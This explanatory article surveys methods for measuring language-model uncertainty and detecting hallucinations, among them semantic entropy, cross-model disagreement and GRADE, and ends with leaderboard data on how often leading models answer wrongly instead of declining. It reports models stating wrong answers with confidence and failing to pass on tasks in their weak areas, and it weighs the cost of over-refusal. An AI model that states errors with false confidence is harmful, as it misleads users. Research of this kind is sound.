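A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the entropy of those probabilities is low when one token has most of the probability. Averaging the entropy over the answer gives an uncertainty score with almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities to write the answer.

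How well token entropy separates right from wrong answers depends on the task. In *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), its AUROC was 0.724 on 500 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, but only 0.599 on 790 questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. Even on the math problems, response length predicted errors better (AUROC 0.849), probably because harder problems lead to longer responses.

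Token entropy also reflects uncertainty about wording. A model may be certain that a town's mayor was Helen Ward but split its probability among answers that begin "Helen Ward", "It was Helen Ward" and "The mayor was". The entropy of the first token is then high even though the answer isn't in doubt.

### Asking the model whether it knows

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models can judge their own knowledge. One score, P(True), is the probability a model assigns to "true" when it evaluates an answer it has proposed. The researchers also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they knew the answer. The models did better than chance.

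Asking a model to say whether it knows the answer works less well. In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) told three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer a question if they were sure and otherwise to write "Unknown". Across six datasets, between 40% and 69% of these choices matched what the models could actually answer.

*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score called Internal Confidence, which needs neither training nor a generated answer. The prompt asks the model to say "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer the question accurately. Without generating a reply, the method computes the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at every layer of the network and for the last few tokens of the prompt, then takes a weighted average.

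The weights are largest at the last layer and last token and decrease in proportion to exp(−d²), where d is the distance from that point. The last layer gets about 72% of the layer weight, the one before it 27%, and the rest about 1%. Including earlier layers helps because the best place to read the probability varies between models and tasks.

Internal Confidence had an average AUROC of 59.8% for Phi-3 with 3.8 billion parameters, 64.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 67.1% for Qwen2.5 14B across two sets of factual questions and GSM8K. These values are modest. If confidence is normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers, an AUROC of 67.1% means the product Y × N from the previous section can be at most about 0.39, compared with 0.25 for an uninformative signal.

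The main advantage of Internal Confidence is speed. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5 14B, it took 0.3 seconds per question and reached 66.8%. The probability of the whole written answer reached 68.5% but took 25 seconds, and P(True) reached 65.2% in 22 seconds. A system could therefore use Internal Confidence to decide whether to look something up before it writes an answer.

### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

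Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids counting differences in wording as uncertainty. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness so the answers can differ. It groups two answers together if each implies the other, which a smaller language model usually checks. It then computes the entropy across the groups.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to a question about who was mayor of a small town in 1974. Six name Helen Ward, three name Carl Dean and one names Ruth Lang. In the simplest version, which counts answers, the entropy is

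−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90

| Ten differently worded answers | Entropy of the wordings | Entropy of the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| All ten name the same person | 2.30 | 0 |
| Six, three and one name different people | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| All ten name different people | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Without grouping, all three cases look equally uncertain. With grouping, the score is high only when the answers conflict.

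Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cite an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task. In Chen and colleagues' test on GSM8K, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.600 and took 152 seconds per question.

### When every sample gives the same answer

If all ten answers name Helen Ward, semantic entropy is zero whether or not she was the mayor. Liu measured how often all the answers agree by drawing ten for each TruthfulQA question. All ten fell into one group for 40% of questions when Liu grouped them by comparing words, and for 79% when Liu compared embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. In a smaller test with 50 questions and five answers each, the rate was 62% with little randomness in sampling and 38% with a lot.

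On collapsed questions, all answers, right or wrong, get the same score. Ties count half, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 by definition. The experiment shows how common this problem can be. Token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.603 on these questions, which is better than chance but weak.

Collapse also limits how many errors a threshold can catch. Suppose 40% of a model's wrong answers are collapsed. These answers have the lowest possible score, so the system can flag them only by flagging every question. At any useful threshold, it detects at most 60% of the errors.

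The likely cause of this collapse is the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, the raw version of Qwen3-14B collapsed on 1.0% and the assistant version on 28.5%. In another series of models, Liu found no collapse in the raw model, 1.5% after training on example responses, and 4.0% after training on pairs of better and worse responses. Training on such pairs rewards the preferred response, so it can concentrate probability on a single answer.

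The problem varies greatly between models. Collapse rates on the same 200 questions were 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tulu-3, so the headline figures don't hold for language models in general. The effect of answer length is unclear. In one test with 50 questions, raising the answer limit from 40 to 200 tokens lowered the rate from 32% to 8%, but a test with 200 questions found a rate of 33.5% at the 200-token limit.

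*Beyond Output Confidence* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines output uncertainty with a measure of how stable an answer is when the model processes the question repeatedly with random variation. On three question-answering benchmarks, the combination did better than output uncertainty alone.

### Comparing answers from different models

A second model may not repeat the first one's mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use this idea, which resembles the ensembles used for image classifiers. They sample answers from the target model and from a group of similar-sized models, then measure how similar the answers are in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. They compute

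aleatoric uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the target's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the target's answers and the group's

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

If the target always names Helen Ward, its aleatoric uncertainty is 0. If the group names other people and the average similarity between their answers and the target's is 0.3, total and epistemic uncertainty are both 0.7. Total uncertainty is the average disagreement between the target and the group. It can be computed without the target's self-consistency, so it combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty only in a formal sense.

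The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, on ten tasks. To keep the comparison fair, they used ten answers for each measure, two from each of the five models for total uncertainty and all ten from the target model for aleatoric uncertainty. Total uncertainty had the higher average AUROC on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 0.13 on German-to-English translation.

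The tests also included two larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the signal remained weak for Claude.

Disagreement between models was most useful where the target model seemed most certain. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, wrong answers had significantly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones. Some earlier systems consulted a second model only when the first was unsure, so they skipped these cases.

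The method works best when a question has one correct answer. Two good summaries of the same article can differ, and the score counts that difference as uncertainty. Models that learned the same misconception will give the same wrong answer, so the group should be diverse. Hamidieh told MIT News, in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, that choosing models from different companies worked better than more complex approaches.

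### Reading the gradients

GRADE looks for missing knowledge inside a single model. Training a network involves computing a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the loss. Wang and colleagues compute the gradient for a question but leave the weights unchanged:

1. The model reads the question, and the entropy of its next-token probabilities serves as the loss. In a second version, the model first writes an answer, and the loss is the negative log probability of that answer.
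2. For each layer, the method computes the gradient of one weight matrix. It also records the layer's hidden states, the numbers the layer computes for each token.
3. It estimates how many directions the gradient and the hidden states each occupy. In the first version, this "stable rank" is the sum of a matrix's singular values divided by the largest. Values of 10, 10 and 10 give 3, while 10, 5 and 1 give 1.6.
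4. It divides the gradient's stable rank by that of the hidden states, which gives one ratio per layer.
5. A small network, trained on questions with known outcomes, turns the list of ratios into a prediction of whether the model can answer.

The comparison in step 4 makes sense because each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of the hidden states, so the gradient can only occupy directions that the hidden states already span. The ratio is meant to measure how much of the activated knowledge would need updating. Dividing also makes the score less sensitive to prompt length. The correlation with length was 0.59 for the rank of the hidden states but 0.18 for the ratio.

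No simple cut-off on the ratio separates answerable from unanswerable questions, because their values overlap. The ratio's pattern across layers differs between them, so the method needs a trained network. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. Align-P, another trained detector, uses hidden states directly.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | GSM8K | MATH |
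|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, summed over the answer | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Align-P | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| GRADE, before answering | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| GRADE, after answering | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

These values probably overstate performance in ordinary use. For most datasets, the researchers kept only questions that the model got right at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. This filter removed 8% to 23% of each dataset, including many of the questions that were hardest to classify. GRADE and Internal Confidence both require access to the model's internal states, but only GRADE needs labelled questions for training.

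The researchers then collected 500 questions on which a model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. This table shows how many of these questions each method identified as unanswerable.

| Method | Questions detected |
|---|---|
| GRADE | 72.6% |
| Align-P | 67.5% |
| Token entropy | 32.8% |
| Agreement among samples | 0.0% |

The zero is inevitable because the questions were chosen for perfect agreement. GRADE's result suggests that a model's internal state can contain signs of an error that don't appear in its answers. But the set contains no questions the model answers correctly, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. GRADE also leads Align-P by only about 25 questions, and each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

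### Whether models act on the signal

Detecting a gap is useful only if it changes what the system does. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether this happens in 16 models. Wang first measured each model's accuracy in eight subject areas and labelled an area "weak" if accuracy was below that model's median. The models then worked on 597 tasks, each with two parts that needed different skills. Depending on the version of the test, they could answer a part themselves, use a tool or pass it on.

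The confident failure rate is the share of weak-area parts that a model answered by itself and got wrong.

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its own accuracy | 60.0% |
| Shown its own scores | 60.5% |
| Shown its scores and told how to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program decides what to pass on | 14.3% |

The second row is the most informative because the models' failure rate didn't fall even when they were given their own scores. Better self-knowledge may therefore achieve little unless models are trained or instructed to act on it.

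The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks because the failure rate counts only parts in weak areas, and those are the parts the outside program passes on. A program that passed on all of them would have a failure rate of zero, however poor the model was. On about 39% of the parts the program passed on, the model would not have failed confidently.

Overall success is a fairer measure. It rose from 37.3% to 47.5% when the recipient of the parts was right about half the time. Wang estimates that the gain would be 25 percentage points if the recipient were right 80% of the time.

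The 16 models were mostly open models from 2024 and 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading proprietary one. The results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Answering with the right amount of doubt

If a model can't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones, refusing whenever it might be wrong means withholding many right answers. Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. Reducing errors to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still meant withholding about 28%.

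The simulation's numbers are consistent with error rates measured over all questions, including those the model refuses. On that measure, for every 1,000 questions, wrong answers would fall from 250 to 50 and right answers from 750 to about 360. Roughly one in eight of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

The proposed alternative is "faithful uncertainty", in which the doubt a model expresses matches its internal confidence. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 are right. If it declines to give any of them, it avoids 40 errors but loses 60 right answers. Adding a phrase such as "I think, but I'm not sure" to each answer lets it keep the right ones while warning the user that any of them could be wrong. Yona and colleagues therefore reserve the word "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence.

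They argue that this goal is easier to reach than eliminating errors. A model is faithful if it sounds sure when it would give the same answer again, and unsure when it would probably give a conflicting one. Researchers can check this without knowing the correct answers, by comparing how sure the model sounds with how consistently it answers. The hedging has to vary from answer to answer, because the same warning on every answer doesn't show the user which ones are less certain.

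Faithful uncertainty doesn't help with errors the model is actually confident about, which Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes". If a model names Helen Ward as mayor ten times out of ten, a firm answer is faithful even if she never held the office. They say only better knowledge can fix such errors.

Liu's results make that limit look more serious. If assistant training makes varied answers collapse into one, the assistant may confidently answer a question on which the raw model would have hedged. The training can then create honest mistakes without removing any knowledge. Yona and colleagues recognise this problem and call for training methods that preserve the raw model's uncertainty.

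Some researchers expect better detectors to find signs of truth inside the model, which would make many honest mistakes detectable. Yona and colleagues doubt that such signs exist for the full range of rare facts, partly because detectors trained on one kind of question often fail on others. GRADE's 72.6% is some evidence for the first view, but it would be much stronger if accompanied by a false alarm rate on questions the model answers correctly.

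### How often leading models answer wrongly in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong guesses. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer counts as zero. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus came first, and even the best models scored slightly above 0. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 67.

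The score and the accuracy together show what a model does when it doesn't get a question right. The first two columns of figures in the table come from three versions of the 2026 leaderboard and show each model at its highest reasoning setting. The other columns are calculated from those two, and are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Model | Score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
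|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Even the leading model, Fable 5.2, gives a wrong answer instead of declining on more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. This is a clear improvement on the other two models, but its higher score comes mostly from knowing more. If it had given wrong answers to 73% of the questions it missed, as Fable 5.1 did, it would still have scored about 64. Only about 3 of the 24 points it gained over Fable 5.1 would then reflect better judgement about when to decline. This fits Yona and colleagues' view that progress on factual questions has come mainly from adding knowledge rather than from recognising its limits.

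The last column, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, is misleading without the accuracy. In an earlier 2026 leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. The rate doesn't show how many questions it declined but could have answered.
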